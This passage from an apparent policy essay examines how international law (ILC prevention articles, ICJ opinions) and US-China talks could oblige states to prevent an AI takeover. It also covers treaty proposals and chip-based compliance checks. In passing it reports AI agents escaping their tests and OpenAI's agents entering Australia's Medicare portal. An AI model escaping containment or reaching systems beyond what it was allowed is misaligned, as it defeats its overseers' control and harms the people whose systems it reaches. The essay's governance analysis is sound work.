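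The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Farmers with dead crops could provide it, but nobody could do so for an AI takeover that had not happened. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, later set out rules that apply before any damage occurs in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles start from the idea that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory is "not unlimited". Under them, a state should require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, assess their risks and notify the countries they might affect. The articles count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk, which fits AI takeover well.

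The articles apply only to harm through physical consequences. An AI system that spread a virus or shut down a power grid would probably qualify, but one that stole data might not. The articles also remain drafts. Pemmaraju, the lawyer who steered much of the work, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly "took note" of them. Parts restate customary law, so states can't simply ignore them, but no government has signed the articles as a treaty.

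The ICJ strengthened the customary duty in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on climate change. According to UNRIC's *Climate*, the court confirmed that every country must prevent significant environmental harm and work with others in good faith. Each state owes this duty to the whole international community, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, so a country doesn't have to be the main victim to object.

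Some high-emitting countries argued that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations. The court rejected this argument, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). By the same reasoning, a weak treaty on AI would not necessarily excuse a state from stronger customary duties.

The opinion isn't binding, and it concerns a danger on which scientists largely agree. It is also about the environment, which a loss of control over AI might not damage. An older ICJ case offers a broader basis. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. The US government could not easily claim to be unaware that AI agents sometimes escape their tests.

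Australia might already have the beginnings of such a case, since OpenAI's agents got into its Medicare portal. It could argue that the United States failed to make an American company contain its agents. But it would have to show serious harm, and it could not take the United States to the ICJ without American consent. Countries could instead ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI. The climate opinion took almost 28 months from request to delivery, according to dates in China Daily and Gilbert + Tobin. In the fictional scenario of *AI 2027*, less than a year passes between the first AI system that greatly speeds up research and the last chance to stop a takeover.

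### What a careful state would do

These duties require due diligence, which means reasonable efforts to prevent harm. A state that tried hard and failed would not have broken the law, but one that never looked for the danger might have. What counts as reasonable depends on the risk and on what the state can do. No court has applied the standard to frontier AI, so the table below is inferred from how the standard works in other areas.

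| Position of the government | What it could do | What due diligence would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts a frontier developer, as the United States and China do | Inspect, license or stop training | Licence the largest training runs, check containment, demand incident reports, keep the power to order a shutdown and warn other countries |
| Hosts makers of advanced chips or of the machines that produce them, as Taiwan and the Netherlands do | Refuse or restrict exports | Track where the chips and machines go and refuse buyers without safeguards |
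| Hosts large data centres for foreign companies | Inspect buildings and cut their power | Know who is using the computers and be able to stop a dangerous run |
| Hosts none of these | Secure its own networks and negotiate | Protect essential services, report incidents and cooperate with other countries |

The United States falls well short of the standard in the first row. It has state laws that require safety plans and reports, but no federal licence for training and no special federal power to stop a training run. It can't easily claim that it lacks the means. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 it began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The licences were meant to keep the chips from Chinese companies, but a government that can track chips through five foreign countries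 can presumably find out how its own companies use theirs.

A country without developers, chips or data centres can do little to prevent a takeover directly. It may help most by noticing trouble and publicising it, as Hugging Face did for OpenAI. It also needs a law ready in case a developer moves there to avoid rules elsewhere.

### Should duties depend on capacity?

Climate law already gives countries unequal duties. According to the American Society of International Law's summary of the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, the Paris Agreement requires states to act with due diligence in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Rich countries have to do more because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to solve it.

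The case for unequal duties seems even stronger for AI. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) described the United States and its allies as dominant in AGI development. Nearly all the companies that design the best AI chips are American or based in allied countries, and TSMC makes most of the chips. Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap, but there are still very few countries that could cause or stop a takeover. It would be unreasonable to expect Malawi to spend as much on AI inspectors as the United States.

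Climate negotiations also show how unequal duties can go wrong. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required emission cuts only from richer countries. The United States never ratified it, partly because China had no target, and China later became the largest emitter.

A small country's emissions add very little to global warming, so exempting it does little harm, but one badly controlled training run in any country could be enough to cause an AI takeover. An exemption for poorer countries could also attract developers that other governments had refused to license. The best division of responsibility is probably to prohibit every country from hosting a large training run without adequate containment, and to make rich countries pay for inspectors, testing and technical help.

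### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese ministry quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

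After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, China and the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

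The announcement left out the most important details: the channel had no starting date, and neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This exchange could do more than the channel to prevent harm, although many of the dangers arise before release.

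Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI "always under human control", Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this commitment, according to VOA. Such an agreement would address one route to disaster but would not affect a company that lost control of its own research agents. As of late November, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue for that month. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

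The incident channel would work only if both governments first learned about incidents themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to do it. In July, such a channel would have been useless until OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

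The channel could still help if an AI system caused a cyberattack that looked deliberate. Quickly explaining that the attack was an accident might prevent retaliation, and that alone would justify having the channel. But the channel deals with the consequences of losing control, and neither country has agreed to limit what its developers build.

### Proposals for a treaty

The Council of Europe adopted a binding international agreement on AI in May 2024. The agreement requires its members to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address extinction, and others want a treaty that does. In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. US Representative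 Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause and a national ban in November 2026.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI takeover, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in any training run and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Since the members would not trust one another, much of the draft concerns how to check compliance.

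Most proposals for such checks start with chips, which are much easier to count than ideas. Llerena draws on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit that has three parts:

- Chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were training.
- Developers would keep records of each training run, so that inspectors could check whether the saved copies matched what the developer had declared.
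- Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A frontier training run would use far more chips, so it would be even easier to catch.

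The calculation covers only the chips that a country has declared. Inspectors can't sample a data centre they don't know about, so tracking matters more than sampling. Tracking would also have to begin early, because developers already own many chips that nobody has tracked from the factory. Research into better algorithms is even harder to detect, since a few people can do it with modest equipment. A treaty could probably prevent the largest training runs for some years, but not stop all progress towards AGI.

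Treaties also take time. Under the US Constitution, a president needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting to ratify one, and Trump has said he won't permit rules that stifle the technology. The UN Security Council could act faster. Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that they warned of the risk AI could pose. The Council can bind every UN member, and in 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution could make every government regulate its largest training runs. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so this also depends on both agreeing.

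### Should a state wait for the others?

Governments that host developers often argue that they can't risk acting first. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A country that stopped its developers might hand that lead to a less careful rival. It would also have less to offer in negotiations, since the rival would already have what it wanted. These are serious reasons for a country not to halt AI development alone for years.

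They are poor reasons to delay less demanding measures. A country that requires its developers to contain their agents, report incidents and keep a working off switch protects its own people first, whatever China does. Under customary law, a state must supervise activities on its own territory even if another state fails to do the same.

International agreements also depend on these domestic measures. The United States can't warn China about an incident that no company had to report, and inspectors can't check training records that nobody kept. A government that waits for a treaty before supervising its developers therefore makes the treaty harder to reach.

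Waiting for every country to agree can also take indefinitely long. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has been open for signature since 1996, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The United States stopped its own test explosions in 1992, without waiting for the treaty.

A government could pass a costly measure, such as a cap on training, now and have it take effect once named rivals adopt the same cap, which would give them a specific offer to accept. A coalition could also put pressure on countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that don't join. The United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to anyone who rejected inspections. This would work only while other countries need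 those chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks they are probably many years behind.
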